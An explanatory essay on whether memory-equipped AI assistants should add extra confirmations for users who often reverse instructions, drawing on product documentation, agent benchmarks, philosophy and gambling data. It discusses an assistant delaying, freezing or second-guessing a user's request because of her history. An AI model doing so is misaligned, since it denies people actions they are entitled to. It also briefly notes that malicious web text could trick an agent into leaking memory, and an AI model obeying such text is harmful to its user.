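# Should an AI assistant add confirmations for users who have often changed their minds?

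## The question, and the parts of an assistant it concerns

An AI assistant with persistent memory keeps information about its user from one conversation to the next. This may include a record of the user's reversals, which are instructions that cancel, undo or contradict earlier ones from the same user. The record covers everything the assistant has stored about these reversals, whether as entries, summaries or learned settings. An assistant that also acts for its user, by sending messages, making bookings or closing accounts, could check the record before acting and add friction for a user who often changes course. Friction here means any added step, delay or effort between an instruction and its execution. Whether assistants should do this depends partly on whether past reversals help predict if the user will reverse the current instruction, and partly on how an assistant ought to treat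 its user.

Maya, an invented user, has reversed three of her last ten consequential instructions. She rebooked a hotel after her flight changed, moved a meeting back to its old time because the assistant had misread the day, and cancelled a newsletter and then resubscribed. She now asks the assistant to cancel her gym membership.

The assistant could end Maya's membership without asking her to confirm. It could ask once, as it would ask anyone ending a paid contract, or it could ask for more confirmation than it would from other people because she has reversed three decisions. The important distinction is between these last two options. If the assistant checks once with every customer, it is responding to the fact that a membership is ending, and Maya's past plays no part. If it checks twice with Maya but once with a neighbour who has never reversed a decision, it is treating her differently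 because of her past.

### How an assistant remembers

The language model underneath an assistant does not remember earlier conversations. It works on the text in its context window, the limited amount it can process at one time, which normally holds only the current conversation. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, compares the window to human working memory and explains that products work around the limit by storing information in files outside the model and retrieving it when it seems useful. A record of a user's reversals may therefore be only a sentence or two of text that the product gives the model along with the user's new request.

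Products store that text in several ways, the simplest of which is the saved entry. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes saved memories in ChatGPT as details the user has explicitly asked it to remember, such as a name or a dietary preference. ChatGPT can also save entries without being asked. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Remember that I don't own a car" as a typical entry.

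Software, rather than the user, writes a generated summary. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, first introduced in April 2025, that builds a picture of the user from many conversations. The process also revises that picture over time, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. Thurrott, a technology news site, dates the rollout of the latest version to 4 June 2026 and quotes OpenAI's admission that the older saved memories could contradict one another. Anthropic has moved the other way with its assistant, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the older system rewrote a summary every 24 hours and supplied it to every new standalone conversation, while the newer one saves individual topics as the user chats.

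The third kind is search over past chats, in which the assistant looks through old conversations and retrieves passages that seem relevant. A Claude user can ask for such a search, which then appears as a visible step in the conversation. Google says that Gemini itself determines whether past chats could help with an answer.

These differences affect what information the model would have when Maya mentions the gym. A list of saved entries might include one line about cancelling the newsletter and another about keeping it, with no note connecting them. A search might return the conversation about the meeting, including the assistant's mistake about the day. A summary might reduce all three episodes to something like "Maya often changes her mind about plans", leaving out the flight and the misread date. That wording is invented, and none of these companies gives an example like it. But Anthropic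 lists "communication preferences and working style" among the things Claude remembers, and a habit of changing plans could plausibly be recorded under that heading.

Systems also differ in when they give the model remembered text. Some text is supplied at the start of every conversation, regardless of subject. Other text is supplied only when the system identifies it as relevant. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, for example, explains that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response. With Anthropic's memory tool for software developers, Claude checks a directory of memory files before it starts a task and can write new files there as it works.

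### Agents and permission prompts

The question mainly concerns agents, which are systems that carry out a task over several steps using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account. An agent asked to cancel a gym membership could find the gym's website, log in, fill in the cancellation form and submit it. The question matters little for assistants that only answer questions, since a user can ignore a bad answer.

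A permission prompt interrupts that sequence. The agent stops before an action, shows the user what it is about to do, and goes ahead only if the user approves. Otherwise, the user can redirect the task. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* states that the company's Work agent stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Other designs let the user set the rule. In the experiment behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants chose between "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and opening private information.

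OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, to ask for confirmation before finalising actions that affect the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The rate was 100% for financial transactions and for changes to sharing permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. The kind of action determined whether the agent should ask. The user's history could not have been a factor, because OpenAI had switched off the agent's memory at launch out of concern that malicious text on a web page might trick it into leaking what it remembered.

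OpenAI and Anthropic have since combined memory and action in the same products. OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, and its *ChatGPT agent* page now directs users to a successor, ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's agents for business workspaces can have memory where the feature is enabled. By default, they need human approval for actions that change something, although whoever builds the agent can alter that, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. In August 2026 Anthropic gave Cowork, its agent for longer tasks, the same memory as its chat assistant. This surely spares users from repeating themselves, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says, but it also means that a remark Maya made in a chat months ago can be available to the system that is about to cancel her membership.

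### Confirmation, warning and scepticism

An assistant that takes Maya's record of changing her mind into account could add a confirmation, a prompt that she must approve before it acts, such as "Cancel your membership from the end of this month?" Or it could add a warning, a statement of a likely consequence, which may or may not require an answer. If the gym might charge a fee to rejoin, most people would want to be warned, whatever their history. But the assistant would need Maya's record to warn her, "You have reversed three recent instructions."

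Scepticism means treating a user's present instruction as weaker evidence of what she wants because of her past behaviour. A sceptical assistant may well ask again, but it could also freeze Maya's membership when she asked it to cancel, or delay the request until the next day in case she changed her mind. Scepticism is harder to see than a second prompt, which Maya can notice and object to. She may never learn that the assistant doubted she wanted to cancel.

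### Three routes from record to response

The most direct way to add these confirmations is a written rule. A company, a developer or the user herself could instruct the assistant to confirm twice with anyone who has reversed more than two of their last ten instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, includes guidance on when to ask. It calls for an agreed scope of autonomy that covers what the assistant may do, at what cost, and when it must stop for approval. It also tells the assistant to lean towards asking before a potentially costly action if the instruction seems out of line with what the user otherwise appears to want, if the user may have made a mistake in the message, or if it is unclear where the instruction came from.

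The document's guidance mostly weighs against counting Maya's record under the first of these, although it does list "user history if available" among the things that help in interpreting an instruction. It tells the assistant to assume that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person, to avoid trivial clarifying questions and to respect the user's final decisions. It also cautions that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train people to approve everything without looking (habituation). One of its worked examples resembles Maya's newsletter. A user asks for a mailbox clean-up, and the model answer proposes showing a list of newsletters before unsubscribing, because that step could be hard to undo. The example gives no history for the user, so the caution is based entirely on the action.

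The second route is a policy learned from the user's reactions. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) proposes leaving the main model unchanged and learning a separate policy for each user that determines when the agent should use memory, call a tool or seek confirmation. One traveller may want a check before every booking, while another wants a direct answer and no follow-up questions. The paper criticizes written rules because a rule in a prompt stays the same even when the user's later reactions contradict it. A learned policy does adapt, so confirmations could become more frequent without anyone having chosen that. If the system counted each of Maya's reversals as a sign that it should have asked first, it would ask her more often, even though no written rule mentioned people who change their minds.

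The last route is unplanned. Remembered text sits in the context window, where it can influence what the model does next. In a benign example from *Dreaming*, ChatGPT with memory on plans a trip to Singapore around restaurants that take reservations because it has a note that the user dislikes cramped solo seating, although nobody wrote a rule about restaurants. In the same way, a note that Maya often changes her mind might lead a model to ask one more question about the gym. It might equally have no effect. Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, describes repeatedly telling ChatGPT to ask her reflective questions one at a time. The preference appeared among her saved memories, but the assistant still did not follow it reliably.

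### Whether any assistant does this today

As of October 2026, there is no known documented case of an assistant that adjusts friction according to how often a user has changed their mind. The help pages on memory in ChatGPT and Claude do not connect memory with confirmations. OpenAI's and Mistral AI's explanations of their approval prompts say that the kind of action triggers them. The Model Spec's guidance on autonomy, side effects and unclear instructions does not mention past reversals. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists no changes on this subject for the update of 18 August 2026, which mainly concerned teenage users and false premises in questions. OpenAI may still use some context for safety and security when a user has turned memory off, but only in rare, high-risk situations, which are unlikely to include a decision about a gym membership.

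Research prototypes come closer. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studies how an agent should get permission to use outside tools, and its formal set-up is useful for stating the whole question. At each step *t*, the system must choose ALLOW, DENY or ASK based on the proposed action *c*ₜ, the current permission policy π and the history of the user's interactions. In Maya's case, the question is whether reversals belong in that history and, if they do, whether they should ever change a decision from ALLOW to ASK. In the paper, history is meant to have the opposite effect. The mechanism should learn from feedback to interrupt the user less, but it must never silently allow an action that the policy does not cover.

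*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system that keeps something much like a stored record. When a user edits one of the system's plans or draft emails, the agent condenses the edit into a short statement, logs it, and uses the log in later planning. But these edits correct the agent's proposals and don't reverse anything the user said herself. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) predicts which permissions a user will grant, partly from past behaviour. It also reports that people become significantly less willing to grant permissions after the agent makes a mistake. That finding is about users becoming wary of the agent, as Maya would have some reason to be after her assistant got the day of a meeting wrong.

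The lack of a documented case is fairly weak evidence that the practice does not exist, because it rests on what companies and researchers have published, not on tests of the products. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Model Spec describes the model, not the entire product, which includes memory as a separate part, and that production models do not yet fully match it. According to the company's memory page, the sources shown under an answer "may not show every factor" behind it. Documentation is a reasonable place to look for a written rule and a worse place to look for a learned policy. It is nearly useless for finding the unplanned influence of a remembered sentence, which the company itself may not know about. An outsider could look for that influence by giving an agent the same instruction many times, with and without a note about past reversals in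 its memory, and counting how often it asks for confirmation.

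## What counts as a reversal

An instruction counts as a reversal if it conflicts with an earlier one, whatever the user's reasons. If Maya asks for a hotel in Leeds and then asks for one in York instead, she has reversed her instruction. Adding that the hotel needs parking would not be a reversal, because the assistant can follow both instructions. A reversal does not always mean that the user changed her mind, since Maya may have wanted York all along and typed the wrong city.

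### Eight events that look alike in a log

Some reversals only correct a slip. For example, a user might ask for a train on the 15th, notice the mistake, and ask for the 16th ten seconds later. She wanted the 16th all along, so the correction shows at most that she sometimes mistypes dates.

Some reversals correct the assistant's own mistake. A user asks for an aisle seat, the assistant books a window seat, and she tells it to cancel. The log now holds a booking and a cancellation under her name, but they are mostly evidence of how reliable the assistant is, rather than how often she changes her mind.

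A third user orders food for a garden party and cancels the order when a storm warning arrives. She still wants a pleasant afternoon for her guests, but she has changed her plan because the forecast changed. Someone who never reversed an instruction after bad news would be a worse planner. Many such reversals may only mean that a user's plans are often disrupted by travel, clients or small children.

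People also give instructions to try something out. A user might have the assistant switch her calendar to a weekly view, look at it for a day, and then switch back. She may have expected from the start to switch back. At most, the reversal shows that she likes to compare options before settling on one.

A real change of preference looks the same in a log as other reversals, though the user experiences it differently. Suppose a user signs up for a weekly vegetable box, cooks from it for two months and then no longer wants it. The box is as described, the price is the same and she understood what she was ordering. Her preference has changed, which is what people usually mean by changing one's mind.

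Giving in to temptation is easy to confuse with a change of mind. Suppose a user tells the assistant on Sunday not to order takeaways on weekdays, orders one on Wednesday night, and regrets it on Thursday. The return of her earlier aim suggests a conflict between a lasting goal and a passing desire. But on Wednesday night, neither she nor the assistant can easily tell whether she is giving in or has thought it over and decided the rule was silly.

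Telling an agent to stop and withdrawing a permission are also reversals. For example, a user sees an agent deleting the wrong photographs and tells it to stop, or she revokes the mailbox access she gave it last week. She may be alarmed, distrust the agent or want to do the job herself. Whatever her reason, she no longer authorises the action, and an assistant should not delay obeying her because she has often changed her mind.

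Finally, the second instruction may come from someone else using the account, such as a flatmate who picks up an unlocked phone and cancels a grocery delivery. This falls outside the definition because two different people gave the instructions. It shows nothing about the account's owner, but a log organised by account would still record it as her reversal.

The user's preference changed only in the cases of the vegetable box and the takeaway, and in one of those it changed back the next morning. In the cases of the slip, the assistant's mistake, the storm and the calendar trial, the user wanted the same thing throughout.

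Maya's three reversals are fairly easy to classify because their causes are known. She reversed the hotel instruction in response to new facts, after her flight changed, and the meeting instruction to correct a mistake about the day. Only the newsletter reversal looks like a change of mind, and even then she may have been finding out whether she would miss it. She therefore changed her mind on at most one of ten instructions, not three, which makes a large difference to what her record could predict. That reversal was also the least consequential of the three.

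An assistant could do the same sorting only if some part of the system had recorded why each change happened. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia paper about the servers that run language models for agents, describes how easily that information is lost. When an agent abandons one plan for another, the server has to stop the old work from affecting the user while keeping any computation the new plan can reuse. The change may result from a user's correction, an expired password, a rejected result, a changed deadline or the agent's own choice of a better plan, but the server receives the same kind of order in every case. A log of these orders would therefore mix Maya's decisions with faults that had nothing to do with her. The paper does distinguish a replacement from a pause, after which the same work may continue, and from a final cancellation, after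 which no new plan follows. These categories depend on what happens next and don't identify who or what caused the change.

### How agents handle a changed instruction

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark for agents whose users send a new message partway through a web task. It has three types of interruption. An addition supplies a detail the user had left out, a revision corrects a wrong detail, and a retraction removes a requirement the user no longer insists on. Additions are not normally reversals, since the agent can follow both messages.

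The researchers started with 165 existing tasks on working copies of a forum, a coding platform, an online shop, a shop's management system and a map service. Each task came with an automatic check of whether the agent had succeeded. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rewrote each task as a flawed opening request and a later message that corrected it. For a revision, the model might insert the wrong date or product into the request. For a retraction, it might add an unnecessary filter. The request and message together had to mean the same as the original task, leaving out the message had to change the answer, and the message had to sound like one from a real customer. The researchers checked the results by hand.

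To time the interruptions, they first let an agent carry out the flawed request to the end and counted its actions. Then they replayed the run, inserted the new message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue. An agent that had taken ten actions would get the message after the sixth, with forms half filled in and pages already open.

This design makes the scoring reliable, because the correct answer to the original task is already known. It also means that the simulated users never change what they want, since each wants the original task done from the start but describes it badly. The benchmark's revisions are closer to the corrected train date, and its retractions are closer to a shopper dropping a filter she never needed. Although its title refers to changes of mind, the benchmark has no case like Maya's newsletter.

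Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed 91 of the 165 tasks after an addition, 89 after a revision and 85 after a retraction, or a little over half each time. Without the later message, it completed 22, 4 and 50 respectively. The 4 is unsurprising, since an agent that isn't told a date is wrong will generally act on it. An agent that isn't told about a retraction can more often reach the right answer anyway. Mistral Large 3, the weakest model, completed roughly a fifth of the tasks with the message. (Two of the paper's appendix tables have their success and failure labels swapped, but its graphs show which reading is right.)

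The comparison runs received only the flawed request, never the full and correct one. The failures in these numbers therefore reflect both trouble with interruptions and the difficulty of the tasks, with no way to tell how much each contributed. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Interruptions mostly did not waste the agents' effort. Opus 4.5 took an average of 12 actions when it received a revision and 16 when it did not. With a retraction, the average fell from 20 to 12. Part of the reduction is probably because an uninterrupted agent may search at length for a product that does not exist. Additions had little effect on the number of actions, but they made some models write much more. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced about 1,700 extra tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per task.

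In a further experiment, the opening request had several flaws, and the user fixed them one message at a time. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 21% of tasks after one message, 36% after two and 42% after three. This rise is largely a result of the experiment's design, because each message supplied something the agent needed. Still, it suggests that a user who keeps amending her instructions is not necessarily getting in the way. DeepSeek V3.1 improved after the second message but fell slightly after the third, from 21.2% to 20.6%.

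An agent's mistakes can add to a user's record of reversals. Zou and colleagues describe a user who asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, then adds partway through that the trip starts at Randyland, an art museum. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong journey. A real user would then have to correct it again. If an assistant counted contradictory instructions without considering why the user gave them, users of a worse agent would have longer records.

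### Which instruction stands

Under the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), an assistant should follow all applicable instructions. An instruction stops being applicable when a later message at the same level of authority contradicts it, overrides it or "otherwise makes it irrelevant", for example by changing the context of the request.

From highest to lowest, the levels are fixed rules, OpenAI's instructions, the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. The order in which instructions were given matters only when they are at the same level. If the developer of a booking app has told the assistant to confirm every cancellation once, Maya cannot remove that step by telling it not to ask. But if she tells the assistant on Monday to keep her membership and on Friday to cancel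 it, the Friday instruction stands, because both are hers and it came later.

People are often less explicit than that. Suppose Maya asks the assistant to cancel the gym and then, a minute later, to find a yoga class nearby. She might be replacing the gym with yoga, or she might have moved on to another subject. OpenAI wants the assistant to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant where plausible, using common sense and cues such as the time between messages. The request to cancel would still stand, since finding a yoga class doesn't contradict it.

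Under the rule, a user's later instructions carry full weight however often they have changed their mind, so Maya's tenth reversal replaces her earlier instructions as fully as her first did. The rule makes an exception when the assistant suspects an instruction is mistaken, but that is a judgement about the particular instruction. The rule also goes by role, so it doesn't distinguish between Maya changing her mind and the flatmate using her phone. The flatmate's message counts as a user message and supersedes hers.

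OpenAI has revised the Model Spec three times since then. OpenAI's notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions mention no change to the rule. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, dates a larger revision to 29 October 2026. That revision reorganises the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency, and adds guidance on context, memory and personalisation. It may also have changed the wording of the rule. The principle seems likely to survive, since an assistant that followed a user's older instructions over her newer ones would be close to unusable.

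### Event or trait in memory

The later-instruction rule determines what the assistant should do now, but not what it should remember afterwards, for which there are roughly three options.

When a user changes their mind, an assistant can overwrite the old entry in its memory. *Mem0* (Chhikara et al., 2025) describes a system in which a language model compares each new fact with similar stored ones, then adds, updates or deletes an entry, or does nothing. After Maya resubscribes to the newsletter, such a system might keep only the fact that she receives it. That is enough for managing her subscriptions, and it leaves no record of reversals for anyone to misuse. But if she had left because the newsletter came every day and returned when a weekly edition appeared, the assistant's memory would no longer show that the frequency mattered to her.

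It can also keep both entries. *Zep* (Rasmussen et al., 2025) describes a system that keeps an outdated fact and marks it with the date it stopped being true. This preserves the order of events and allows them to be counted, but it preserves the reason for a change only if someone writes it down. In the case of Maya's meeting, the assistant would have to store a note about its own mistake next to the note about her instruction. Keeping both entries is also risky because a search may return the old entry without the newer one, and the assistant may then act on an instruction she has withdrawn.

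Or the system can summarise the reversals as a trait, such as "often changes her mind". This loses the most information. It leaves out the dates, the causes and the seven instructions that Maya didn't change. It also leaves out the subject, so a habit with newsletters seems to apply to gyms too. With dated events, a reader could see that the last reversal was in March, but the trait will look as true in three years as it does now. It is also hard to dispute. Maya could answer "you moved the meeting twice" by pointing out whose error it was, but "often changes her mind" doesn't refer to any particular event.

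Such a sentence is not an instruction, so under OpenAI's rule it cannot supersede anything Maya tells the assistant. It could still have some influence, because OpenAI allows a user's history to override the lowest-ranking defaults without an explicit request. In its explanation of the document, OpenAI gives tone and style as examples of defaults that can shift this way. It gives truthfulness and objectivity as examples of defaults that should change only on explicit instruction, so that the change is visible.

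Researchers have tested only whether memory systems replace outdated statements with newer ones. *LongMemEval*, a benchmark published by Wu and colleagues in 2025, includes questions that require the current version of a fact the user has updated over a long series of chats. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, gave systems a stream of facts in which later ones contradicted earlier ones. Systems were much more accurate when a question depended on one updated fact than when it required combining several. In the main comparison, accuracy on questions that combined facts stayed below 10%. The models date from mid-2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current products.

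Both tests reward a system for returning the newest version of a fact. A system could get full marks without distinguishing between a corrected typing error, a response to news and a change of mind. It could also store an unflattering sentence about the user, since neither test checks for one. These failures matter more than returning an outdated fact when deciding whether to add confirmations, and a test for them would not be hard to design. It could give a system histories with the same number of reversals but different causes, and compare the summaries the system writes.

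### Whether changing course is a fault

Most of the eight events give no grounds for criticism, though a phrase like "often changes her mind" is rarely a compliment. The possible exception is someone whose preferences actually change without any new fact to explain it, and philosophers disagree about whether that person has done anything wrong.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman defends the value of stable intentions. People have too little time and attention to work out afresh what to do at every moment, so they settle some matters in advance and plan around them. Once Maya has decided on a Tuesday evening class, she can arrange a lift and a babysitter, and her friends can make their own plans accordingly, but all of these arrangements depend on her keeping to the decision. A sensible person therefore habitually leaves settled questions closed unless something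 important changes. Bratman defends this habit on practical grounds, arguing that people who have it tend to do better over time than people who reopen everything.

Richard Holton extends this to temptation in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). He describes a resolution as an intention formed to hold out against desires one expects to have later, and weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily. This differs from the older idea that a weak-willed person acts against her own best judgement, and the difference matters because temptation often changes the judgement itself. By Wednesday night, the user with the takeaway rule may sincerely believe that one curry will do no harm. If she reopens the question then, she will probably choose the curry, so she does better not to reopen it.

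Brian Hedden denies that rationality makes any such demand. In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), he argues that what is rational for someone at a given time depends only on her state of mind at that time. Her earlier beliefs and preferences matter as evidence, much as another well-informed person's opinion would, but she doesn't have to match them. One of his arguments starts from imaginary cases in which a person divides into two or changes so much that it is unclear whether she is still the same person. We seem able to say what the resulting person should believe or choose without settling that question. He also argues that rationality should depend on what a person's own mind can access, which excludes past attitudes she has forgotten. On this view, Maya makes no mistake in cancelling a newsletter on Monday and resubscribing on Friday, provided each choice fits what she wanted that day.

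A series of choices can be foolish even when each choice is sensible, which is a difficulty for Hedden. Suppose two gyms each charge £40 every time someone joins, and Maya's preference between them flips every month. Being at the gym she currently prefers is worth an extra £50 a month to her, so each switch looks like a gain of £10. Over a year she switches eleven times, pays £440 in fees for those switches, and spends six months at the second gym. When she prefers the second gym, she would value those six months at £300, which is less than the fees. When she prefers the first, she would count them as a loss even before the fees. By either preference, she would have done better to stay at the first gym.

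Hedden's best reply is that the loss does not show any one choice was irrational. Two people with opposed aims can each act reasonably and leave both worse off, and Maya in January and Maya in February are in a similar position. He can also explain why she should often stay put by appealing only to her present concern for her future money, not to consistency. If she foresees in February that she will want to switch back in March, the second fee counts against the first switch, and £80 in fees is too much to pay for a £50 benefit.

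Bratman answers this well by pointing out that intentions exist to spare people from forecasting their future preferences before every choice, and that a habit of sticking with decisions gets most of the benefit of forecasting with much less effort. Hedden could accept this and still hold that a habit can be useful without being a requirement of rationality. He could also raise an older objection, that choosing a bad option yesterday doesn't make it a good one today. Bratman agrees. His argument is about when to reopen a question, and once someone has reasonably reopened it, she should decide on the merits.

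The disagreement gives an assistant less reason to criticize the user than it first appears to. Both sides accept reversals that correct errors or respond to new facts, and both weigh the disadvantages of switching. Holton's account comes closest to supporting some resistance, but it requires an earlier resolution, and few instructions to an assistant express one. Maya, for example, never resolved to stay away from the newsletter. Bratman's account is also hard to use in defense of an extra confirmation. When Maya asks the assistant to cancel her gym membership, canceling is her settled intention, and she may already have planned around the money and the free evenings, so a second "Are you sure?" invites her to reopen a settled decision.

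## What a record of reversals predicts

Even if Maya did nothing wrong by changing her mind, she may be more likely than other people to regret cancelling the gym. If so, an assistant would have some reason to use her record, much as a restaurant might phone to confirm a table for someone who often fails to turn up. But three reversals in ten instructions is a small sample, and the chance that she will reverse the next one is probably much lower than 30%.

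### A short record and the base rate

Suppose users reverse 10% of instructions of this kind on average. This base rate is invented for the example, because no AI company appears to have published a real one. Even if every user had the same 10% chance of reversing each instruction, about 7% of users would reverse three or more out of ten by chance. On a service with a million users, about 70,000 people would have a record like Maya's or worse. They would reverse an average of one of their next ten instructions, the same as everyone else.

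People probably differ in how often they change their minds, and a user with three reversals is somewhat more likely to be someone who does so often. A good estimate of her reversal rate therefore falls between the base rate and the rate in her own record, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. The estimate moves towards her own rate as her record gets longer.

One standard way to do it starts from a Beta distribution, a curve that describes how a rate varies from person to person. Under the curve known as Beta(2,18), the average user reverses 10% of instructions, and nine users in ten have a rate between about 2% and 23%. The curve serves as a prior, meaning an estimate made before looking at the individual's record. Its two numbers work like a head start in the count. The assistant treats each new user as if it had already seen 20 of her instructions, of which she reversed 2 and kept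 18. If she then reverses *r* of her next *n* instructions, the estimated chance that she will reverse the following one is

(2 + *r*) / (20 + *n*).

For Maya this gives 5/30, or 16.7%. On these assumptions, there is a five-in-six chance that she will let the gym cancellation stand. If she had reversed 15 instructions out of 50, her own rate would still be 30%, but the estimate would rise to 17/70, or 24.3%, because luck is a less plausible explanation for that rate over 50 instructions than over ten. The estimate from ten instructions is very uncertain. The same calculation gives a 90% chance that Maya's underlying rate is between 7% and 29%, a range that includes the base rate.

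The strength of the pull depends on how much people really differ, which is an assumption in the example. The table changes only that assumption and keeps the base rate at 10%.

| How much users differ | Prior | Estimate after 3 reversals in 10 | Estimate after 15 reversals in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | Beta(0.2,1.8) | 26.7% | 29.2% |
| Moderately | Beta(2,18) | 16.7% | 24.3% |
| Hardly at all | Beta(20,180) | 11.0% | 14.0% |

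The same three reversals could therefore justify an estimate of 11% or of nearly 27%. Keeping Maya's record more carefully would not settle which is right, because the answer depends on other users. To set a threshold such as "three out of ten" without guessing, a company would have to check many users' histories to see whether those who reversed a lot in the spring also reversed a lot in the autumn.

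### Which reversals to count

The estimate of 16.7% also counts all three of Maya's reversals, although at most one of them, the newsletter, was a change of mind. Counting only that one gives 3/30, or 10%. Her record would then give the assistant no reason to treat her differently from a new user.

This holds only if the base rate also counts only changes of mind. Suppose instead that the 10% covers every kind of reversal and that a third of those are changes of mind. The base rate for changes of mind would then be 3.3%. With a prior of the same weight, Maya's record of one in ten would make her slightly more changeable than average, but the chance that she would change her mind about the gym would be only about 5.6%, or one in eighteen. An assistant that compared all of Maya's reversals with other people's changes of mind would make her look much more changeable than she is, and it could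 easily make this mistake if the two numbers came from different logs.

The formula also depends on Maya's next instruction resembling the earlier ones. Ending a gym membership doesn't much resemble moving a meeting. People can easily drop a newsletter and pick it up again, so they have little reason to think hard before doing either. Many of the same people will think for weeks before ending a contract. Someone who travels constantly for work may rebook hotels every month but never reverse a decision about her own money. Her hotel record might be a good guide to whether she'll change her next booking, but useless for predicting whether she'll reverse other kinds of decisions.

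An assistant could allow for this by giving less weight to records from other domains. If it counted each of Maya's ten instructions as a fifth of an instruction about gyms, she would have 0.6 reversals in 2, and the estimate would be 2.6/22, or 11.8%. The fifth is as arbitrary as the prior, but the calculation shows how quickly a record's effect on the estimate shrinks when the earlier decisions were of a different kind, and none of Maya's were about a membership.

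### Cancelled withdrawals in online gambling

Gambling companies have the kind of data on reversals that AI companies have not published. They log every deposit, bet and withdrawal under a customer's account. The logs include one clear kind of reversal, in which a player asks to withdraw winnings, then cancels the request while it is still pending, making the money available to gamble again.

The *Online Supplement for Changes to the Playing Field*, which accompanies a study of European sports bettors, gives a real base rate for reversals. Among 9,529 customers who made withdrawals, the average customer reversed about 8% of them and the median customer reversed none. Neither age nor gender made a detectable difference. The similarity to the invented 10% is a coincidence, and the 8% would be easy to confuse with the share of all requests that were reversed. Men in the sample completed an average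 of 2.46 withdrawals each and reversed 0.47, so they reversed about 16% of all their requests, twice the figure for the average man. The pooled rate is higher because a small number of customers reversed a great many withdrawals, and they count for more in a total than in an average across people. A company that took its base rate from the total would overestimate the average customer's reversal rate by a factor of about two.

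The same figures suggest that customers do differ. Only 13.0% of those who bet less heavily ever reversed a withdrawal, but those who did averaged three reversals each. We would expect this clustering if some people are prone to reversing, but also if a player repeatedly requested and cancelled the same payout in one evening. Totals for a single period aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

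A study that follows people forward in time is better evidence. In *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2022) used the records of three operators in six European countries. They summarised 30 days of behaviour for each of 25,720 customers who had gambled on at least three days in December 2020, then looked at who excluded themselves in January 2021. Self-exclusion means asking the site to block one's own account, for anything from 24 hours to an unlimited period. 414 customers (1.61%) did so.

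Customers who had often changed their own gambling limits were more likely to exclude themselves later. The association was statistically significant in Austria, Germany, Spain and Sweden, and went in the same direction in Poland and Slovenia. Cancelled withdrawals, the closest thing in the data to Maya's reversals, were significantly associated with later self-exclusion only in Spain, where the sample had 787 customers and 49 self-exclusions. Hopfgartner and colleagues summarise an earlier, smaller analysis of 2,696 customers of the betting site bwin, which found that self-excluders had more money involved in reversed withdrawals.

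The strongest figures are for people who had excluded themselves before. Of the 204 customers who had self-excluded in the previous 30 days, 26 (12.75%) did so again in January, compared with 1.52% of everyone else. They were about eight times as likely to self-exclude, a far larger difference than the one assumed for Maya. Yet about seven in eight did not self-exclude again that month. The 26 also made up only 6% of all January self-exclusions, so an operator that watched only customers with a recent self-exclusion would have missed the other 94%.

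Hopfgartner and colleagues tested how well online gamblers' records predict self-exclusion. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen self-excluder above a randomly chosen other customer, so guessing would score 0.5. Flagging anyone with a recent self-exclusion scored between 0.51 and 0.55. Machine-learning models that also used limit changes, payment methods and types of game did better. The researchers trained each model on five countries and tested it on the sixth. The best models scored 0.73 to 0.79 in the four countries that shared an operator, but only 0.67 in Spain and 0.70 in Sweden, which each had a different operator. Even there, the customers were still gambling online and the models were still predicting the same event. An assistant that used reversals about newsletters to predict reversals about gym contracts would have to generalize across a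 bigger difference.

These records also predict something a little removed from the question about Maya. A person who excludes herself wants someone to stop her gambling, which isn't the same as wanting her last instruction undone. Self-exclusion isn't a reliable sign of a gambling problem either. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, point out that many problem gamblers never exclude themselves and that many people who do have no such problem. Their later paper, *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling* (2026), cites a study of 7,732 self-excluders, half of whom had opened their accounts less than a week earlier. Some of them may have been just trying out the site.

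That 2026 paper used a questionnaire about gambling problems instead. Among the 1,611 customers it studied, the leading predictors included the number of deposits per session, the amount bet per day and the length of sessions, none of which is a reversal. When a company has a full record of what someone is doing now, the count of past reversals may add little. The same could be true for an assistant that can see Maya has already joined another gym.

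### The British ban

Britain's gambling regulator treated cancelled withdrawals as a warning sign but chose not to act on individual records. In May 2020 it told online operators to stop letting customers cancel withdrawals until further notice. After consulting on a permanent rule, the Gambling Commission announced in *Online games design and reverse withdrawals* (2021) a ban from 31 October 2021 that covers every customer of every online operator. In the accompanying guidance, the Commission asks operators to make withdrawing money "as frictionless as possible".

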